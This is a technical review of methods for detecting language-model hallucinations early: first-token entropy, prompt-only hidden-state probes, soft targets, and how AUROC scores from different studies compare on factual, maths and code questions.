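# Detecting hallucinations early: how much the first tokens of a response reveal

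## What is predicted, from which tokens, and how success is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that is false or not supported by the document they are working from. A hallucination detector estimates how likely a response is to contain such an error. Most detectors judge the finished response. Early detection uses only the opening of the response, or even the prompt alone, so that a service can stop, check or replace a bad answer before anyone relies on it. Most of the evidence comes from freely downloadable models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) answering short factual questions. It is uncertain how well this evidence applies to the largest commercial models, partly because outsiders cannot examine their internal workings.

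### How a model writes a response

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of generation. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces one output token. It then produces the rest one at a time, using each new token as input for the next step, until it generates a special end token.

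At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Ordinary decoding never revises a token, so a wrong name influences everything that follows it.

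The simplest warning sign is the spread of those probabilities, which is measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible next tokens. If one token has 97 percent of the probability and three others have 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If four tokens have 25 percent each, it is 2 bits. High entropy means that several continuations are plausible. This is weaker evidence of ignorance than it sounds, because the probability may be split between "The" and "It" as the first word of a sentence whose content is not in doubt.

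A second source of evidence is the hidden state, the long list of numbers that each of the model's layers computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, in this case whether the answer will be wrong. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, collected answers from six open models, labelled them right or wrong, and trained small networks with a single layer of 256 units on the models' internal values. Training a probe doesn't change the language model, but it requires labelled examples, whereas computing entropy requires only the probabilities.

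*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, sorts detection methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the text, gray-box methods use token probabilities, and white-box methods use hidden states or other internals. Entropy is a gray-box signal. Probes are white-box, so only a model's owner and people who run an open model themselves can use them.

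Commercial providers have also been restricting access to token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI cut the number of candidate tokens it reports from 20 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which return probabilities only in some configurations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, 164 of the 710 model endpoints that responded to a test (23 percent) supplied token probabilities.

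### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was later applied to summaries unfaithful to their source document, and then to false statements about the world. These definitions can conflict, because a true answer can still be unfaithful to the source. In the paper's example, a prompt contains a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where he lives. If the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the answer is true but contradicts the passage.

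A factual error and a lack of support in a supplied source are separate failures, although the broad use of "hallucination" covers both. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, to mean inconsistency with the training data or the input. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data.

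Most experiments avoid the dispute by asking a model questions with known answers and labeling each response right or wrong. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) say they use "hallucination detection" to mean predicting correctness on closed-book questions, where the model has no documents to consult. They say this follows common benchmark practice.

Checking a response against a reference answer takes little work. Snyder and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capital letters. On 100 responses from one model, this crude rule agreed with the majority of three human labellers 98 times. Li and colleagues needed a more flexible method for their 17 datasets, so they had GPT-4o-mini label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and left the abstentions out of the scoring. Judging whether a source supports a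 response takes more work, because someone has to compare the two passage by passage. Human annotators did this for RAGTruth, a widely used collection of responses that models wrote from supplied documents.

A right-or-wrong label lumps together errors with different causes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) singles out confabulations, which are wrong claims that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The paper separates confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, and from systematic failures of reasoning. Entropy suits confabulations because the variation in answers is reflected in the model's probabilities.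 It can miss a misconception learned from thousands of web pages, because the model may give that answer a probability close to 1.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both document questions that a model can answer correctly but gets wrong, with high certainty, under an ordinary prompt, so missing knowledge does not explain every confident error. Gabriel and Wang do not expect their signal to catch high-confidence falsehoods reliably. Benchmarks count confident errors the same as other wrong answers, so a detector can score well on average and still miss nearly all of the confident ones.

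Most of this literature uses short factual questions, which rarely produce reasoning errors. A single label on the final answer is also too coarse for long reasoning. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats hallucination as a state that can start, persist and end partway through the reasoning.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that the stand-in matters. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, they tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three open models and four tasks. On short factual questions, most of the measures separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well or better. On RAGTruth, where the label records whether the source supports the response, their performance was much closer to guessing, and for one of the models the best predictor was the length of the response.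 The ranking of the measures on one task was also almost unrelated to their ranking on another. A measure's good result on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that it will work for a system that summarises documents.

### Three meanings of "early"

Suppose a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and a model produces the invented response below. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the response has 31 tokens. The letters mark three points at which a detector might make its prediction.

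> **(A)** The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris **(B)**, on the left bank of the Seine. It opened in 1889 for a world's fair, and its builder was Auguste **(C)** Rodin.

The first 28 tokens are fine. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower and Rodin was a sculptor, so the error begins at token 29, "Auguste". The onset is the position of the first wrong or unsupported token.

At point A, the model has processed the prompt but written nothing. A pre-generation prediction, made at this point, lets the service decline to answer, fetch documents, or pass the question to another model without first generating an answer. But there is no answer yet to label as right or wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) argue in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* that the target should be a probability, and that a label from one greedy answer is a noisy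 substitute. They sample ten answers per prompt and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong. If three of the ten are wrong, the target is 0.3, whereas a single label would have to be 0 or 1.

Point B is detection within the first *k* tokens. Here *k* is six, so that the window reaches "Paris", the first answer token, meaning the first token after any preamble that carries content of the answer. Gabriel and Wang compute their score at this token, and the score is essentially entropy converted to a confidence between 0 and 1. The location of the answer also matters for probes. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), detection peaked at the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct.

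The difference between A and B is smaller than it looks, because the model computes the probabilities for a token before picking it. If a response consists only of the word "Paris", the entropy at the first answer token depends on the prompt alone. Papers that refer to "the first token" may therefore mean a measurement that needs no generated text.

In the sample, a detector at B would probably report low risk, and it would be right about Paris. That result has little bearing on whether the builder's name, 23 tokens later, is correct. The usual string-matching rule would also miss the wrong name and mark the response correct, because it contains the reference answer "Paris".

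A detector for point C has to run for the whole response and flag the error at token 29. "Early" here means early in the error, even though almost all of the response has already been generated. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied this case on RAGTruth responses from four open models. They found that the first token of an unsupported passage is much easier to distinguish from supported text than the tokens after it. This may be because the first wrong token makes the next ones easier to predict. In the sample, several names could follow "its builder was", but once "Auguste" is in place, "Rodin" is an easy guess, so the entropy drops although the text is still wrong.

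The benefit of early detection depends on how the service delivers text. If it holds the response back until the detector reaches a verdict, the reader waits for every token the detector needs. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives 10 milliseconds a token, or 100 tokens a second, as an example speed. At that speed, waiting for the whole sample takes a third of a second, and waiting for a 1,000-token response takes ten seconds. If the service shows tokens as they are generated, the reader does not wait, but a later alarm lets more wrong text through. At the reading speed Agrawal and colleagues use, around 6 tokens a second, someone reading the sample would reach "Auguste" after almost five seconds, long after the model had finished. This gives the detector extra time, which it would not have if a program acted on the output immediately.

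Many responses are also short. In the 2024 logs from Microsoft's Azure cloud that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the median response was 41 tokens in conversation and 8 in coding. A coding response would therefore usually end before a detector that needs ten tokens could make a prediction.

In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), the detector raised an alarm on average 1.2 tokens after a factual error began, an interval known as the detection delay. Stopping there would have saved 18.4 tokens per hallucinated response. This saving doesn't account for the loss from interrupting good responses, which is unlikely to be small because about 28 percent of the tokens the detector flagged were not errors.

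### Scoring a detector

The standard score is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easier to understand as a count of pairs. Take every possible pair of one wrong answer and one right answer, and ask how often the detector gives the wrong one the higher risk score. Suppose that three wrong answers receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers receive 0.5 and 0.2:

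| Wrong answer's score | Higher than the right answer at 0.5? | Higher than the right answer at 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | no | yes |

Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.

A detector's accuracy can be misleading when one kind of answer is rare. In Snyder and colleagues' experiments, Falcon-40B answered only 6 percent of questions about birthplaces correctly. A detector that called every answer wrong would have been 94 percent accurate without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and its AUROC would have been 0.5.

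To act on a score, a service also needs a threshold above which it flags an item. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector in the table flags two of the three wrong answers and neither right one, so its recall is 67 percent and its false-alarm rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 100 percent but also flags the right answer at 0.5, which raises the false-alarm rate to 50 percent. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases because it summarises all thresholds. It does not show how many errors a detector catches at a false-alarm rate that users would tolerate.

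Studies also differ in the items they pair. Gabriel and Wang compare whole answers, while Snel and Oh compare single tokens and report an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of an unsupported passage and slightly above 0.5 for the tokens that follow. An AUROC of 0.8 for answers is therefore not directly comparable to 0.8 for tokens, because a detector that scores answers can raise at most one false alarm per response, while one that scores tokens can raise up to 31 in a response as short as the sample.

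## Predicting errors before the first token is generated

The natural baseline for a detector that reads generated tokens is one that reads only the prompt. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so predicting errors from it takes very little extra compute and doesn't delay the response. If a prompt-only probe reaches an AUROC of 0.77 and a detector that reads the first answer token reaches 0.78, waiting for that token gains almost nothing.

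### How a prompt-only probe works

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest versions of such a probe, on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on each question and save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.
2. Let the model answer with greedy decoding, and mark the answer right or wrong.
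3. Average the hidden states of the questions with right answers, and separately those of the questions with wrong answers.
4. Score a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the line from the "wrong" average to the "right" average.

The score is score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where h is the new hidden state, w is the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the averages are (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with the hidden state (3.5, 2) scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.4. The score is positive, so the question falls on the side of the right answers.

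Each layer has its own hidden state, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had to choose which layer to probe. They set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions, only for making this choice. Early layers did poorly, the AUROC levelled off about halfway through each model, and the best layer usually lay between the middle and the end. They then tested the probe on questions they had not used to choose the layer or compute the averages.

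About 160 labelled questions were enough to train a usable probe, and 2,560 matched the result from the full training set of 48,540. Fitting the probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, because nearly all the computation is in running the language model.

### Earlier work

The idea goes back to 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic asked in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. They added an output to models with up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. On TriviaQA, the estimate reached an AUROC of 0.864. The training also changed the language model itself, so this was not a probe in the sense used here.

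In one of their examples, the P(IK) estimate was 18 percent for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78 percent, although the training had used only questions without added text.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects a particular model's knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right, but the difference was so small that general difficulty probably accounts for much of the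 signal.

Two studies from 2024 applied the idea using probes that leave the model unchanged. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) removed the need for reference answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, computed the entropy across the groups, and trained a linear probe to predict whether that entropy would be high or low. The probe predicted entropy only slightly less well at the last prompt token than at the end of the answer, but entropy is only a proxy for error. Predicting entropy is also open to shortcuts. On one biomedical dataset, a probe could score well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

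In *FactCheckmate*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) predicted errors directly by averaging the hidden states over all the prompt tokens and feeding the average to a small nonlinear network. From the question alone, the network classified 66 to 77 percent of cases correctly, depending on the model and dataset, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. To check whether it was merely recognising hard questions, they repeated the test on word embeddings, the raw vectors for each token before any layer has processed them. Accuracy fell to 52 percent, and they concluded that question difficulty did not explain the result. However, this test covered only one model and one dataset, and later evidence suggests the opposite.

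### Transfer to new subjects

A probe can do well on the kinds of question it was trained on by learning which topics a model is weak on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore tested the probe they had trained on TriviaQA on five other datasets. They compared it with two other methods. The first, which they call an assessor, predicts errors from a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate OpenAI model, without access to the tested model's internals. The second uses the confidence the tested model gives when asked for a figure between 0 and 100 percent. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

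| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training subject) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

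On TriviaQA the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models. The wording of a question is therefore enough to predict many errors, which undercuts the word-embedding test in *FactCheckmate*. That test may have failed because it averaged raw word vectors, which gives a much cruder summary of a question than the one the assessor uses.

With unfamiliar subjects, however, the probe beat both alternatives for every model on birth years and cities. This is the study's best evidence that the hidden state contains information about the model's chances of answering correctly that is not in the question's text.

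None of the methods worked on GSM8K. The hidden state may still contain a signal for mathematics, because probes did reasonably well when trained and tested on the same dataset. But the directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, so a high score on one is usually a poor predictor of the score on another. To monitor several kinds of question, a team would need labelled examples of each.

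Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when a model replied "I don't know", its hidden state tended to lie at the far "wrong" end of the line. At the other end they found confident mistakes. For example, Mistral 7B said the writer A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882, and this question had one of the highest scores among those answered incorrectly. The probe seems to track something close to confidence. If so, it will miss many of the same errors that entropy misses.

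### Mathematics, code and long reasoning

Probes can predict a model's success in mathematics if they are trained on maths problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes this way. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over three test sets, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the problem and 0.61 for the problem's length.

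The result was weaker for a model that reasons at length. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much reasoning it writes before answering. The researchers sampled five answers to each problem and took the most common one as the model's answer.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
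| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

More reasoning puts more text between the prompt and the answer, and any of that text can affect whether the answer is correct. Lugoloobi and colleagues take the 0.76 at high effort as a sign that the information is still present but no longer in a form that a linear probe can extract.

The evidence for that reading is weak. The nonlinear probe did slightly worse than the linear one at medium effort. On a separate set of competition problems, where the probes predicted the share of correct samples, the nonlinear probe's predictions at high effort correlated with the true values at only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. The model also made few errors at high effort, and one of the three test sets, the 2025 AIME competition, has just 30 problems, so a few answers could noticeably change the average.

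The same competition problems came with difficulty ratings based on how students had done. Linear probes predicted these ratings with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. As with P(IK), much of what a probe picks up appears to be general difficulty. This need not matter if the only goal is to catch errors. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of several models, and on one maths dataset they matched the best single model at up to 70 percent lower cost.

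For code, linear probes predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass. They scored 0.90 and 0.91 for two small coding models, but a words-only classifier scored 0.84 and 0.86. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.71. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) reports a probe score of 0.881 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's first attempts at 444 programming tasks. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, since longer tasks tend to be harder. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still scored 0.842.

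### Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Not every attempt to predict errors this early has succeeded. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict what a model would do after writing out an explanation. The probes often predicted which option Llama 3.1 8B would choose in a multiple-choice question, or whether it would decline to answer. But probes trained to predict whether the chosen option would be wrong performed close to chance.

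Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can only use knowledge the model has already encoded, so it can't predict a mistake when the model lacks the fact that would expose it. That explanation seems to apply equally to open questions, where probes do work, so something about the multiple-choice format probably contributes to the failure. A model that knows nothing about a question with four options still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and a probe can't predict which guesses will be right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason.

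The negative result also has exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, Miftakhova and Zaytsev report AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.69 for linear probes on two Qwen models. Question length alone gave 0.59 and 0.60, so the probes did better than guessing but not much better than question length.

### Predicting a risk instead of a verdict

Most of these probes learn from one answer per question, marked right or wrong. The share of wrong answers among ten samples, which Miftakhova and Zaytsev use instead, is an estimate of the expected error rate over all the answers the model might give:

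p* = Σₐ p(a | x) · wrong(a)

Here x is the prompt, p(a | x) is the probability that the model produces answer a, and wrong(a) is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Take an invented case in which someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened:

| Answer | Probability | Wrong? | Times drawn in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.40 | 0 | 3 |
| 1887 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 1900 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
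| 1878 | 0.15 | 1 | 2 |

The true risk is p* = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. If each answer were a single token, greedy decoding would pick 1889, and the question would enter the training data as "right" with a target of 0, even though the model's sampled answers are wrong 60% of the time. In practice, nobody can list every possible answer, so training uses the estimate from the ten samples, called the soft target, which is 0.7 here. The soft target is noisy, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. But it is correct on average, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same samples has a lower variance.

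To train a model to predict whether it can answer a question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and added a copy of the question to the training data for each one, labelled "known" if the answer was right and "unknown" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers therefore had a target probability of two-thirds. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) follows this approach with 20 samples per question.

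Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested soft targets on five models with up to 9 billion parameters and three datasets in which the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. They used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each prompt token. Soft targets raised the probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 on each dataset, averaged over the models. But on MMLU-Pro, where the answer is a single token, soft targets lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.57 for the larger of the two Qwen models.

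Switching to an attention probe often helped more than using soft targets did. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, the AUROC rose from 0.59 with a linear probe to 0.77 with an attention probe, and adding soft targets raised it to 0.80. The linear probe used the average of all prompt tokens at the last layer. Earlier studies had found middle layers more informative, so a better linear probe might have narrowed the gap.

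Even a perfect estimate of p* can show only how risky a question is, not which sampled answers will be wrong. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model computes the hidden state at the last prompt token before the random draws begin, so that state is identical for all ten samples. Any detector that uses only the prompt must therefore give the three right answers and the seven wrong ones the same score.

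Random sampling limits the AUROC of any detector that runs before the first token. Suppose that half of all questions have a 0.2 risk of a wrong answer, the other half have a 0.8 risk, and a detector outputs each risk exactly. If the model samples one answer to each question, 80 percent of the wrong answers come from the risky half and 80 percent of the right answers come from the safe half. The detector then ranks a random pair of one wrong and one right answer correctly 64 percent of the time and ties them 32 percent of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If every question had a risk of 0.5, the AUROC would be 0.5. Greedy decoding removes this limit because the prompt then determines the answer, but a small classifier may still be unable to predict whether that answer is right.

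*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) reports the same limit for other behaviour, such as deception. The researchers trained networks to forecast, from the prompt alone, the range of internal states a model would go through over many sampled answers. The forecasts gave a fair idea of how much the answers to a prompt would vary. But a probe that used only the prompt had to give the same score to all four answers sampled for that prompt.

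### How much the answer adds

The most useful comparisons put the same kind of probe at both positions. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) does this for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about a supplied passage in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's results allow the same comparison for their attention probe with soft targets. The table gives the average AUROC over the models in each study.

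| Study and test | Before the answer | After the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, English questions | 0.765 | 0.847 | 0.082 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev, SQuAD | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.043 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev, Natural Questions | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.004 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev, HotpotQA | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.065 |

Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts. The gains also vary widely between models. In Singh's study, the complete answer added 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.14 for Mistral 7B. On Natural Questions, one of Miftakhova and Zaytsev's five models had a better score before the answer than after it.

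Singh's AUROCs for Hindi and Hinglish are much higher, from 0.89 to 0.97 before the answer and 0.95 to 0.99 after it, but they are less reliable for two of the three models. Qwen2.5 7B gave acceptable answers to only about 3 percent of the Hindi questions and 6 percent of the Hinglish ones. Mistral 7B gave only 17 acceptable answers to 2,242 Hindi questions, so its AUROC can shift a lot if two or three of those answers change. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B are more reliable because it answered about 24 percent of the questions acceptably in each language. Its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.96 before the answer and 0.95 to 0.97 after it.

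*FactCheckmate* found a similar gap. On Natural Questions, accuracy averaged 75 percent from the question alone and 80 percent with the answer included. But on a set of medical exam questions, accuracy was slightly higher from the question alone for three of the six models.

Errors are harder to detect in longer responses based on a supplied source, both before and after the response is generated. On RAGTruth, the attention probe scored between 0.56 and 0.67 before the response and between 0.56 and 0.65 after it, so it remained weak even with access to the whole response.

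Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) make the strongest claim for prompt-only prediction in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They insert a few artificial tokens into the input and train the vectors for these tokens to make the model's hidden states easier for a linear probe to read, without changing the language model itself. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, their method, applied before the model answered, beat an ordinary linear probe applied afterward.

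The two sides of this comparison use different detectors, so it does not show that the answer adds nothing. After the answer, the new method also beat the ordinary probe in eight of nine cases, for example by 0.868 to 0.755 for the largest model on TriviaQA. The result does show that a better probe can improve detection more than a later reading position can. A first-token detector that beats only a plain linear probe on the prompt has therefore not yet beaten the best prompt-only method.

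The improvement requires extra computation. Training took about 85 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for the largest model on GSM8K. The inserted tokens also alter the hidden states of everything after them, so a service that needs the model's normal answer would have to process much of the prompt twice. The method still transferred poorly between datasets. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, using a Gemma model from Google, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63.

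## Reading uncertainty at the first answer token

The prompt-only probes described above need labelled examples and often fail on kinds of questions outside their training data. The entropy at the first answer token is a simpler signal that needs no training, and it tends to be lower when the answer is right.

When a response opens directly with the answer, measuring uncertainty at the first answer token is another form of pre-generation prediction, but it requires no labeled data. If the response opens with a preamble, the signal comes later and also reflects the words already written.

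### Computing first-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang compute their score in five steps:

1. Let the model answer the question once with greedy decoding.
2. Skip spaces, punctuation and stock openings such as "Answer:" to find the first answer token.
3. Take the 100 most probable tokens at that position.
4. Rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Compute the entropy H of the rescaled probabilities and convert it to a confidence.

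The conversion is φ = 1 − H / log 100. The highest entropy that 100 tokens can have is log 100, so φ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter as long as H uses the same one. In bits, log 100 is 6.64, which gives these values for three simple cases:

| Probabilities at the first answer token | Entropy in bits | Confidence φ |
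|---|---|---|
| One token 95%, another 5% | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Two tokens 50% each | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Ten tokens 10% each | 3.32 | 0.50 |

An even split between two answers therefore scores 0.85. A service that treated φ as the probability of being right, and accepted everything above 0.8, would accept these even splits. Gabriel and Wang say that each service must calibrate its threshold for its own subject, which means checking the error rate at several thresholds on questions with known answers. A good AUROC does not rule out this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

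Very different probability distributions can also produce the same score. If one token has 90 percent and 40 others share the remaining 10 percent equally, the entropy is again 1 bit and φ is again 0.85, even though one token is far more likely than the rest.

Entropy also rises when a model splits probability among different spellings of the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The model gave "Saint" 24 percent, "C" 13 percent and "St" 12 percent, all of which can begin an accepted form of the name. But greedy decoding picked "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, which had 31 percent, more than any single correct opening. The entropy would have been high even without "Mos".

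### Accuracy on short factual questions

Gabriel and Wang tested the score on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. A larger Qwen model graded the answers.

Their main comparison was with semantic agreement, the share of sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer. To measure it, the model samples ten more answers and a second model groups the answers by meaning. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

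| Dataset and model | Answers correct | First-token confidence | Semantic agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

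On average, first-token confidence scored 0.820, semantic agreement 0.793 and stated confidence 0.700. First-token confidence used about 1/11 of the generation compute of semantic agreement, which requires eleven answers instead of one, plus further work to group answers by meaning.

The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Gabriel and Wang resampled the questions 1,000 times to check whether the differences were stable. First-token confidence was significantly better than semantic agreement in only three of the six rows (Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA). Mistral on PopQA alone accounts for about 40 percent of the total difference. So they describe their method as matching semantic agreement, not as beating it everywhere.

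One token does as well as ten full answers, Gabriel and Wang argue, because sampling uses a lot of compute to estimate a distribution the model has already computed. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 70 percent, ten samples could easily include five or nine answers of "Paris", whereas the probability itself has no sampling noise. Another of their results fits this explanation. Measuring only how often the sampled answers began with the same word as the greedy answer gave an average AUROC of 0.752, well below the 0.820 from reading the probabilities directly.

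They also measured the correlation between first-token confidence and semantic agreement, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. Combining the two in a simple statistical model raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average over first-token confidence alone, so most of the information semantic agreement gives about correctness is already available at the first token. The exception was Mistral on TriviaQA, where adding semantic agreement raised the AUROC by 0.045. A service that has the time and compute to generate the extra samples may still benefit from them.

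Wrong answers tend to be longer, so the score might also merely reflect answer length. Confidence was slightly lower for longer answers, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. After Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness, almost no correlation remained on PopQA (−0.02 to −0.04), but a correlation of about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA for Llama and Mistral. Length therefore has a small effect of its own on TriviaQA, explaining about 3 percent of the variation in the score.

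First-token uncertainty had an average AUROC of 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA. Semantic agreement fell by a similar amount, from 0.839 to 0.748, so the drop is not specific to the first token. The overall average of 0.820 therefore depends heavily on the choice of datasets.

Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with a probe. The prompt-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, about the same as Gabriel and Wang's 0.73 to 0.79. The two studies used different questions and marking, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but nothing in them suggests that first-token confidence is more accurate. Its advantage is that it needs labelled examples only to set the threshold.

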